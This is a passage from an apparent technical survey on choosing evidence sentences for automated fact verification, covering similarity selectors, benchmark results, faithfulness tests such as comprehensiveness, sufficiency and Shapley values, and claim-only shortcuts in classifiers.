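The model describes the query q and the passage d with n slots, whose content it learns in training. For each slot, a measures how far the text fills the slot, from 0 to 1, and v is the value the text gives it. K is large when both texts fill a slot but with different values, such as two different population figures, and α sets K's weight in the score. On the Wikipedia pairs, this score ranked the contradiction first three times as often as SparseCL, the previous specialised method. A system could use this score when the label is "refuted" and plain cosine when the label is "supported".

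### Refutations in other words

Some refutations share little wording with the claim, like the sentence about the museum's charges from May. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), which presents an early version of the dataset now called AmbiFC, contains a real example. The claim is "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." One Wikipedia sentence lists hot, sweet and mild as the most common varieties of Italian sausage. According to the next sentence, sweet sausage differs from mild in having added basil, which refutes the claim. But this sentence's cosine similarity to the claim, based on word counts, is 0.52, while the list of varieties scores 0.55.

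Encoders can handle paraphrase, but they favour text that names the subject. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested encoders on questions such as who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The encoders favoured a short text that repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews over a longer one that named the publisher, Ubisoft, amid unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. The short text was on the right subject but supported no answer to the question. Across 250 such pairs, even the best encoders chose the text with the answer less than 10% of the time. The researchers built the pairs to combine several known weaknesses, so failure should be rarer in ordinary documents.

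An encoder's learned knowledge of the world can also distort the ranking. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that eight retrieval models gave higher scores to passages that mention the answer the model would predict, even when the passage expresses the wrong relation. A sentence that mentions the familiar answer in passing could therefore rank above a sentence in the same source text that states an unexpected but decisive fact.

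One remedy is to search with both the claim and its explicit negation, as *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) does to collect evidence on both sides. But if negation barely changes the encoder's vectors, the two searches may return the same sentence.

### Evidence in several sentences

Alt and colleagues give the example of a claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in New York City. One source sentence identifies *Telos* as an album by the band Forevermore, and another gives Indianapolis as the city where the band formed. The two sentences refute the claim only together, because the one about the album doesn't mention where the band formed and the one about Indianapolis doesn't mention *Telos*. A third sentence repeats the information about the album and could replace the first. A selector needs to find only one of several equally good sentences, and displaying two that repeat each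 other adds nothing.

Alt and colleagues assembled 1,000 claims to measure how well different methods handle such cases. They took 400 from FEVER, 400 from HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 200 from WiCE, which uses real Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite. Each claim came with a list of candidate sentences, about 13 on average for FEVER and 42 for WiCE. Each method ranked the whole list, and the researchers counted how far down a user would have to read to collect a sufficient set.

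Let m be that number and m* the smallest number possible for the claim. The rank of the result is

r = m − m* + 1

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/r over all claims, and the success rate is the share of claims for which m = m*. In the *Telos* example, r = 2, so the reciprocal rank is 0.5. The user needs at least two sentences but has to read three to get them from the paper's ranking, so the ranking doesn't count as a success.

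The "one-shot" methods rank all the sentences at once, and the "incremental" ones choose each sentence based on those already chosen. The last three columns of the table give MRR by the number of sentences the claim needs.

| Method | MRR | Success rate | One sentence | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot similarity | 0.47 | 32.4% | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Incremental similarity | 0.49 | 33.5% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
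| One-shot inference model | 0.31 | 22.5% | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One-shot fine-tuned reranker | 0.67 | 55.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| One-shot GPT-4o | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Incremental GPT-4o | 0.75 | 62.9% | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

OpenAI's newer reasoning model o3 reached an MRR of 0.88 on half of the claims, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o on the same half.

The figure of 0.74 implies that the most similar sentence was sufficient for between about half and three quarters of the claims that need only one sentence. Let p be that share. Each of the other claims adds at most 1/2 to the sum, so p + (1 − p)/2 must be at least 0.74, which means p is at least 0.48 and can't be more than 0.74.

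Only about 33% of the claims in the benchmark need just one sentence, so even a perfect selector limited to one sentence could not have exceeded that share. The most similar sentence alone was enough for between 16% and 25% of all claims. Alt and colleagues deliberately included many claims that need several sentences, so these shares don't describe ordinary use. In FEVER as a whole, far fewer claims need a combination of sentences.

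Similarity beat the inference model, even though the inference model's training is much closer to the idea of support. The gap is small when one sentence is enough (0.74 against 0.67) and wide when two are needed (0.39 against 0.12). Alt and colleagues suspect that the inference model gives low scores to sentences that supply only part of the evidence. For example, the sentence that identifies *Telos* as Forevermore's album neither entails nor contradicts the claim, so the correct inference label is neutral, the same as for every irrelevant sentence. Its similarity score is higher because it mentions the album. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. An incremental version of the inference method did slightly worse, with an MRR of 0.29, probably because the model was trained on single-sentence premises.

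Similarity also failed when the evidence was split across sentences. One claim was that a national service scheme began in 1951 and ended in 1959. The shortest sufficient sets had two sentences, one for each date. The sentence that similarity ranked first was in none of the sufficient sets, and a user would have had to read eight sentences to complete one. The user would have had to read four sentences with incremental GPT-4o ranking and 14 with the inference model.

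### What readers did with partial evidence

Alt and colleagues also ran a user study in which five computer science students judged 100 claims. In half of the trials, the students saw GPT-4o's top-ranked sentence and could reveal more sentences one at a time. In the other half, they saw a fixed set of sentences that a language model had selected.

| Result | Ranked sentences | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
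| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

The students needed 1.88 sentences on average for a full verification, so a display with one fixed sentence would often have given them too little evidence. When the fixed set was inadequate, they mostly said that they couldn't decide and seldom guessed wrong. That is encouraging, but they weren't shown a predicted label. A user who reads "refuted" above an inadequate sentence might be less likely to notice what is missing. The study tested neither this possibility nor sentences chosen by similarity.

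### "Not enough information"

The label "not enough information" is correct when no set of sentences in the source text entails the claim or its negation. Because this depends on the whole text, no single sentence can establish it. The Shakira sentence from FEVER helps a reader see how close Wikipedia comes to settling her citizenship, but the reader would still have to check that no other sentence settles it. Alt and colleagues left claims with this label out of their benchmark because they have no correct evidence to rank.

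A selector returns a sentence even when none supports the label, and that sentence will probably look like evidence. In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, Atanasova (2022) used sentences that overlap heavily with a claim but don't contain enough information to decide it to train classifiers to recognise insufficient evidence, which they often fail to do. In one example, Atanasova removed the modifier of a number from the evidence. Human annotators judged the remaining text insufficient, but two classifiers still classified it as sufficient. In such a case, the classifier wrongly outputs "supported", and the most similar sentence will seem to confirm the mistake unless the user notices the missing detail.

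If the label is right, showing the sentence can still be useful, as long as the caption describes it as the closest match and not as the reason for the label.

### Sentences that conflict

The nearly 11,000 claims in the AmbiFC data come from yes-or-no questions people typed into a search engine, whereas FEVER's claims were invented. Annotators read whole Wikipedia articles, about 60 sentences per claim, and marked any sentence that was enough to persuade them the claim was true or false. About 88% of the sentences weren't enough to persuade them either way, even though they came from an article on the right subject. A model trained on FEVER to extract evidence scored 75.4 on FEVER and 19.8 on these claims, on a scale from 0 to 100 where both missed sentences and false alarms lower the score.

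For 15% of the claims, some sections of the article supported the claim and others refuted it. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK and false in the US. Whichever sentence a selector returns for this claim, the user sees a clear answer, even though the correct answer depends on the country.

The conflict can also occur within a section. Both supporting and refuting sentences appeared in 23.1% of the sections that refuted a claim overall and in 11.3% of those that supported one. A rule followed by an exception would produce this mix. In such a section, the classifier may correctly output "refuted" while the selector displays a sentence that supports the claim when read alone.

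Annotators often disagreed about these sections, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only 0.36. They were split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections and between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, but between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. So they mostly disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient, and less often about its direction. For real questions, whether a sentence supports a label can depend on the reader.

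### When one sentence can be enough

One sentence can justify a label if it settles the claim on its own and nothing elsewhere in the source text qualifies or contradicts it. The reader must also be able to tell what the sentence is about, either from its wording or from the display. Many FEVER claims have such a sentence, and for them the result depends on how well the selector finds it. A developer can improve selection by replacing cosine similarity with a fine-tuned reranker or a large language model. In tests by Alt and colleagues, this raised MRR on one-sentence claims from 0.74 to between 0.90 and 0.94.

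No selector can find a single sentence that supports the label when the evidence consists of two facts in different places, when sections conflict or when the correct label is "not enough information". Depending on how the claim is worded, one sentence may also be enough for one label but not the other. A sentence that reports nausea in one trial is enough to refute "None of the six trials reported side effects." To support that claim, a user would need either a sentence that summarises all six trials or the results of each one.

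## What it means for a classifier to rely on a sentence

Whether a classifier relies on a sentence depends on what the classifier would have done if the sentence had been missing or different. Reliance therefore depends on the classifier, unlike support, which depends only on the sentence, the claim and the label.

A sentence can support a classifier's label even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. For example, a classifier might output "refuted" because the claim contains the word "nobody", while the source text happens to include a sentence that refutes the claim. A classifier can also rely on a sentence that supports the opposite label. It might misread "The museum never charged before June" and output "refuted" for the claim that entry was free in May.

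### Corroborative and contributive attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between two meanings of "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output. It compares only the content of the source and the output, so the same sources would count if a different model had produced the same output. Contributive attribution finds sources that led a particular model to its output.

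Their definition of contributive attribution covers only training data, and it compares the model with one trained without the source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which is the same diameter in different units.

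In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply the contributive idea to text that a model reads when it answers, which requires no retraining. A sentence contributed if removing it makes the response less likely. They point out that when a model misreads a sentence, a corroborative method may find no source, because nothing in the text supports the false statement. A contributive method should find the misread sentence.

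Choosing the most similar sentence is at best a rough form of corroborative attribution. The corroborative methods that Worledge and colleagues list include a system that ranks web paragraphs by cosine similarity.

Reliance is a property of a particular model, so the result of a test on one classifier may not hold for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, by removing one sentence at a time from the passage. For every pair of models, agreement on which sentences mattered was lower than agreement on the answers.

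### Plausibility and faithfulness

Support and reliance describe a sentence, but when a system displays that sentence as an explanation, the explanation can also be described as plausible or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A sentence displayed under the label "refuted" is plausible if readers accept it as a reason for that label. If the display implies that the classifier refuted the claim because of the sentence, the explanation is faithful only to the extent that the classifier relied on that sentence.

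Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings nor human-marked reasons, since people can't see how the model works and can only report what seems reasonable to them. They also rule out testing faithfulness by how well people perform with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights which answers to trust, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

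Measurements also suggest that plausibility and faithfulness are separate. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) scored highlighted words in e-SNLI by how closely they matched the words humans had marked, and by how well they preserved the model's prediction when the other words were deleted or replaced. The two scores had no detectable correlation in any of the three models (absolute value below 0.04). With about 400 examples per model, Basu and Chakraborty could have missed a weak correlation.

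A developer can train for both properties at once. In *Read it Twice*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a selector for fact verification with one objective that rewarded choosing the sentences people had marked. Two faithfulness objectives rewarded choosing sentences whose removal made the classifier do worse, and sentences that were enough for it on their own. On claims from Chinese social media and news, the full system scored about 71 out of 100 for its labels, and removing either the first objective or the faithfulness objectives lowered this to about 68. But the faithfulness objectives use the correct label, so when the classifier is wrong, they don't measure which sentences it relied on for the label it gave.

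Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will sometimes misrepresent it. The usual tests fit this view because they return a number.

### Removing the sentence, or keeping only the sentence

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for ERASER. Let c be the claim, T the source text, r the displayed sentence and y the label that the classifier gave for the full text, whether or not that label is correct. Then

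comprehensiveness = p(y | c, T) − p(y | c, T without r)

sufficiency = p(y | c, T) − p(y | c, r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the label's probability when the sentence is removed, so a high value indicates that the sentence mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when only the sentence is kept. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value is better, because the classifier is then almost as confident with the sentence alone as with the full text.

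The museum example shows how the two work together. The claim is that the museum was free to enter in May. Sentence 1 says that it was free in April, sentence 2 that it charged visitors from May, and sentence 3 gives the opening hours. The following probabilities are invented:

| Text given with the claim | Probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.95 |
| Without sentence 1 | 0.94 |
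| Without sentence 2 | 0.20 |
| Sentence 2 alone | 0.93 |
| Sentence 1 alone | 0.10 |

Sentence 1, which is the most similar to the claim, has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Removing it barely changes the classifier's output, and the classifier doesn't predict the label from it alone. Sentence 2 has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.02. The classifier relied on sentence 2, so a system that displayed sentence 1 would give an unfaithful explanation of a correct label.

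Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the effect of removal on a logarithmic scale:

log-probability drop = ln p(y | c, T) − ln p(y | c, T without r)

This is 0.01 for sentence 1 and 1.56 for sentence 2. The measure depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 counts the same as one from 0.02 to 0.01. That suits long generated responses, whose exact wording always has a tiny probability. For a classifier with three labels, the difference between the two probabilities is easier to interpret.

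A score needs a baseline, because removing any text can have some effect. On FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues removed between 1% and 50% of the words in order of importance and averaged the results. Removing the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered inputs, lowered the label's probability by 0.212, compared with 0.034 for random words. Ranking by attention weights gave a drop of 0.037, about the same as for random words. LIME's words matched the human markings only slightly better than random words did (0.291 against 0.244 on a scale up to 1), so most of LIME's advantage would not have been visible in a comparison with human markings.

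Sufficiency also needs a comparison with the claim alone. If a classifier outputs "refuted" purely because of the claim's wording, it will do so with any sentence as the source text, and every sentence will appear sufficient. Basu and Chakraborty correct for this by measuring how much of the effect of the full input remains:

retention = (p(y | kept text) − p(y | empty input)) / (p(y | full input) − p(y | empty input))

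For fact verification, the natural "empty input" is the claim without any source text. If the classifier in the museum example assigned "refuted" a probability of 0.10 given only the claim, the retention would be 0.98 for sentence 2 and 0 for sentence 1.

### Duplicate, joint and opposing sentences

Removing one sentence at a time, a procedure called leave-one-out, gives a clear answer when one sentence does all the work. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Source texts often break that assumption. Consider a text with two relevant sentences, A and B, and these invented probabilities for the classifier's label:

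| Case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B state the same fact | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A and B work only together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B pushes against the label | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The claim alone decides | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the museum text also contained "Visitors have had to pay since May," removing either sentence about the charges would not change the label, because the other would remain. By the definition of reliance, the classifier then relies on neither sentence, even though removing both changes the label. The definition therefore has to apply to sets of sentences too, so that the classifier counts as relying on the pair.

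In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact needed to answer a question is repeated in long documents with charts and tables. In one report, the number that answers a question appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For 19.5% of a sample of 154 questions, a required fact also appeared outside the passages that the benchmark's annotators had marked.

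They then gave four models six-page inputs that contained both a marked passage and a copy. When they covered only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they also covered all known copies, only 20% to 53% did. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers became wrong only when the copies were covered too, so testing the marked passage alone would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. The percentages are rough because each is based on 25 to 32 answers, but the effect was large in every model.

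The remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact, searched for passages that might repeat it, and had the model check each one. For the three models they compared in full, covering the confirmed passages cut survival to between 32% and 38%. Covering every passage that contained the key figure or phrase cut survival further but hid three times as much of the page, because a figure such as "41%" recurs with unrelated meanings. A similarity score could help find these copies, since sentences that state the same fact are often similar.

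If sentences A and B state the same fact, testing the model with A removed, with B removed and with both removed still can't establish which one it used when both were present.

**Joint evidence.** The claim about the album *Telos* needs one sentence that names the band and another that gives the city where the band formed. Removing either sentence lowers the label's probability by the full 0.80, so leave-one-out counts the whole effect twice, once for each sentence. Keeping either sentence alone also lowers the probability by 0.80. A system that displayed only the sentence about the city would show a sentence that the classifier relied on but that couldn't have produced the label by itself.

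**Opposition.** In the third case, removing B raises the label's probability from 0.70 to 0.90, so B's comprehensiveness is −0.20. The classifier responds to B, but B can't be its reason for the label. This could easily happen with a most similar sentence, such as when a text quotes a false claim before correcting it. The quotation would probably push the classifier towards "supported" and the correction towards "refuted".

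Some explanation methods discard negative effects. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do so in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* because negative values make their calculation unstable when it traces influence through several steps, though they acknowledge that these values can be useful. Checking a displayed sentence, however, requires keeping the sign of its effect.

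### Testing subsets with Shapley values

Leave-one-out considers a sentence only when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the sentence's effect over every possible selection of the others. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the standard formula for the parts of an input:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

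The sum runs over every set S of sentences that doesn't contain sentence i, and n is the number of sentences. For a classifier, v(S) can be the label's probability given the claim and the sentences in S. The factor in square brackets is the share of all orderings in which exactly the sentences in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v from adding sentence i to the sentences before it, taken over all orderings.

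With two sentences there are two orders. B comes first half the time and second half the time:

φ(B) = ½ [v(B) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(A)]

For duplicates, this is ½ · 0.80 + ½ · 0 = 0.40. The results for B in all four cases are:

| Case | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B state the same fact | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A and B work only together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
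| B pushes against the label | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| The claim alone decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives credit to duplicate sentences, which leave-one-out does not, and it divides the effect of joint evidence between sentences instead of counting it twice. The sentences' values always add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the full text and its output on no text. But sentence B receives 0.40 whether it is redundant or indispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for two identical AI models, which each receive half the credit although either could be dropped without loss.

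Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can distinguish duplicates from joint evidence, but not from cases where the claim alone decides the label. To tell which case applies, a developer needs all three measures or the underlying probabilities. *MinShap* (2026) describes a trade-off between Shapley values, which are stable but don't identify redundant parts, and leave-one-out-style methods, which test for redundancy but can be unstable.

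Duplicates also dilute Shapley values. If five sentences state the decisive fact, each receives 0.80 / 5 = 0.16, and a less important sentence that appears only once might rank above them. This is a drawback when explaining a label, unless the developer groups sentences that state the same fact. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats the dilution as an advantage because it rewards documents that contribute something unique.

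The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Leave-one-out needs one run of the classifier per sentence, plus one for the full text. Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset of sentences, which is 256 runs for eight sentences and more than a billion billion for a 60-sentence article. In practice, developers estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. ContextCite also samples subsets, and fits a simple additive model to the results.

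### Are shortened texts a fair test?

A classifier is trained on complete texts, but removal tests give it incomplete ones. If its confidence falls, the cause might be the missing information or the unfamiliar form of the input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the cause isn't ambiguous for a single trained classifier, because the tester removed part of the input and the output changed. Training on shortened texts would have produced a different classifier, which might have reacted differently.

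They still see a problem, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. For example, a classifier might learn to judge the sentiment of single words, and a test might replace the word with a blank marker. The classifier never saw the marker in training, so its output for the marker would depend on settings such as the random starting values of its weights. Every explanation would then compare the classifier's output for a word with an arbitrary number.

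Their solution was to add a copy of each training example with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and changed the test results considerably. On FEVER, removing the most influential words their best search method could find lowered the label's probability by 38 points in ordinary classifiers and 24 points in the retrained ones.

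Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores. The retrained classifiers may also have learned to classify texts from the remaining words, in which case part of the difference reflects a real change in what they rely on. Either way, the results describe the retrained classifier, so a developer who wants to explain a classifier already in use would first have to replace it with a retrained one.

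Researchers still disagree about which classifier to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that a removal test is valid only if the model has been trained on inputs with that kind of removal. Basu and Chakraborty prefer to leave the model unchanged, because an audit concerns the model that people use. They vary the test instead, either deleting the words outside the explanation or replacing them with words from other examples, and compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size.

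An explanation can look better or worse than random selections depending on how the other words are removed. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, words chosen by attention beat 86.4% of the random selections when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced them. For a Qwen model, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Agreement between the two methods is much better evidence than a high score from one. With deletion, explanations did worse than random selections in 18 of 56 English tests, which a raw score would not have shown.

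These experiments removed scattered words, leaving broken sentences. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, so the objection should be weaker for comprehensiveness at the sentence level. It is stronger for sufficiency if the classifier was trained on long articles and rarely on one-sentence source texts. A tester can change the sentence instead of removing it. If "From May it charged every visitor five pounds" becomes "From June it charged every visitor five pounds", the text stays natural, and a classifier that relies on the date should no longer output "refuted".

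*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that removal tests of any form are unreliable for large language models. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter the answer. Edited texts may contain patterns that a model can exploit. A model may also answer from what it learned in training, and some models still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed.

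Variation between runs is a smaller problem for a fine-tuned classifier, which normally returns the same probabilities each time it receives the same input. Classifiers are still sensitive to small changes in the input, so the tester should also remove other sentences of similar length and compare the effects. The test remains a valid test of reliance even when a classifier answers from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that if a prediction stays the same after the supposed reasons are removed, the explanation did not identify the prediction's true basis. If the classifier had learned about the museum's charges in pretraining, it might output "refuted" without sentence 2, and a comprehensiveness near zero would then be the correct result.

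## Why similarity does not by itself show reliance

In the museum example, the selector returned the sentence about free entry in April, while the classifier relied on the one about charges from May. A better encoder might have ranked the sentence about charges first, but its agreement with the classifier would still have been partly luck, because the encoder receives no information about the classifier.

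### The argument

1. A separate selector computes its choice from the source text and the claim alone.
2. It therefore returns the same sentence for any two classifiers, and for one classifier before and after fine-tuning.
3. Different classifiers can rely on different sentences of the same text, or on none of them.
4. The choice alone therefore can't show which sentence a particular classifier relied on.

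The selector returns the sentence s with the highest cos(c, s). The classifier outputs a probability p_θ(y | c, T) for each label y, where θ stands for its weights. The selector's formula doesn't contain θ, so the selector would return the same sentence even if a developer retrained, replaced or deleted the classifier.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from how the selector works, so only step 3 needs an example. Suppose three classifiers read the museum text, and all of them output "refuted" for the claim that entry was free in May. These are invented probabilities for that label:

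| Text given with the claim | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without sentence 1 (free in April) | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Without sentence 2 (charges from May) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| No source text | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Classifier A relies on the sentence that refutes the claim. Classifier B has learned that a source sentence identical to the claim except for one word usually goes with "refuted", so it treats free entry in April as a contradiction of free entry in May. Classifier C has learned that claims containing the word "free" are usually false, and the source text has no effect on its output. A user would see the same label, confidence and sentence for all three. Sentence 1 is a faithful explanation only for classifier B, although it doesn't support the label.

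Selecting the most similar sentence does not provide evidence that the classifier relied on it, because anyone with the text and the claim could have predicted the selection without knowing that a classifier existed. The classifier may still often rely on that sentence.

### Randomising the weights

Researchers in image classification had a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for the methods that produce these maps.

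The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, and also randomized each layer on its own. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how images relate to their correct labels. For example, if a method's explanations of CT scans stay the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, they don't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

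Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a model or training data. These outlines can look like an explanation because they include the edges of the object that determines the label.

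A separate similarity selector is much like an edge detector for text. It finds a sentence on the subject of the claim, which often contains the decisive information, without using the classifier. It would therefore fail both tests completely. If a developer randomised the classifier's weights, the labels would become arbitrary, but the sentences displayed under them would stay the same and look as sensible as before.

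*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the test used purpose-built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. This limitation matters for methods that take the network as an input, because only an experiment can show how sensitive they are to its weights. A separate selector doesn't take the classifier as an input, so it would fail the test on any dataset.

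Passing the weight test doesn't make an explanation faithful either. A program that picked a sentence number using the sum of the classifier's weights would pass, but its choices wouldn't explain the classifications.

### Selectors that use the label or the hidden states

A developer can make the selector depend on the classifier by adding the predicted label to the query, or by using an inference model to rank the sentences according to that label. The selector then receives only one of three labels from the classifier, so for a given claim and source text it can return at most three different sentences, however many classifiers the developer tries. Classifiers A, B and C all output "refuted", so the selector would return the same sentence for all three. If that were sentence 2, the display would be faithful for classifier A but unfaithful for classifier B.

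A stronger objection is that the selector could use the classifier's own hidden states, which change with the weights. Step 1 of the argument would then no longer hold, and the selector would probably pass the weight test. But cosine similarity between hidden states still doesn't measure a sentence's effect on the label. The similarity score uses only the classifier's encoder and ignores its output layer, so two classifiers with the same encoder and different output layers would get the same sentence, even though they might rely on different ones.

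The source sentence most similar to a claim can have no effect on the claim's label. Suppose a simplified classifier adds up the vectors of the source sentences before its output layer. The claim's vector is (3, 3, 1), sentence X's is (3, 3, 0) and sentence Y's is (0, 0, 3). The cosine with the claim is 0.97 for X and 0.23 for Y. If the output layer uses only the third entry, Y determines the label and X has no effect on it. X still has the higher cosine because cosine similarity counts all the entries, including those the output layer doesn't use.

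Real hidden states could still be a better guide than this example suggests, and measurements on generated answers, described below, give a mixed picture.

### Classifiers that answer from the claim alone

Classifier C is the hardest case because the source text contains no sentence that the classifier relied on, so even a perfect selector could not return a correct one.

The usual way to find out whether a dataset makes such a classifier possible is a hypothesis-only baseline, which is a classifier trained and tested without the source text. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) defines one as

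p = softmax(U g(h) + b)

Here g(h) is an encoder's representation of the claim h, U and b are learned weights, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. The source text doesn't appear in the formula, so if the baseline does better than guessing, it must be using the wording of the claim, the frequency of the labels or knowledge from pretraining.

Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. published baselines of this kind in 2018. Both groups' baselines scored well above chance on SNLI and on MultiNLI (MNLI), a later corpus that covers many kinds of writing. Negation and other function words in the claim were strong signs of a contradiction. In 2019, Schuster et al. published a claim-only analysis for fact verification.

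Even very simple methods can use these clues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a classifier that only counts the words and word pairs in the claim. It labeled 54.3% of the MNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. On ANLI, a corpus whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same method labeled only 42% to 43% correctly.

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that the clues exist, but not that a classifier trained on both texts uses them. To test whether such a classifier does, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on intact MNLI pairs and then deleted all the nouns from the test pairs. Without their nouns, the museum claim and sentence 1 both read "The was free to enter in".

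They report the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

R = 100 · (s_changed − s_chance) / (s_intact − s_chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on the intact pairs. Its R of 72 corresponds to an accuracy of about 73% with no nouns in either text. On ANLI, a larger RoBERTa model fell from 56.1% to about 39%, not far above guessing. Seven general language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning showed the same contrast, with R between 36 and 70 on MNLI and between 14 and 29 on ANLI.

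The models might have memorized the MNLI pairs during pretraining. To rule this out, the researchers took sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write new claims for them. Volunteers checked the labels. Of the resulting pairs, 168 imitated the style of MNLI and 148 avoided its best-known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested this way did better on the pairs that avoided the clues.

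But the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact pairs without clues. A model that can use a shortcut may therefore also be able to judge the claim from the source text, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that benchmark scores can't show which method a model used if both lead to the right label. A model may use the shortcut for some claims and the source text for others, so its average accuracy doesn't show which it used for the claim a user is looking at.

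### Claim-only results in fact verification

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares nine systems on four datasets, including ClimateCheck, which pairs climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts.

The most accurate system on ClimateCheck was a Longformer model fine-tuned on the claims alone, with 61.8% accuracy. Systems that used retrieved evidence did worse, including the winner and runner-up of a 2025 fact-checking competition. If a developer attached a similarity selector to that Longformer model, every label would come with a sentence the classifier had never received.

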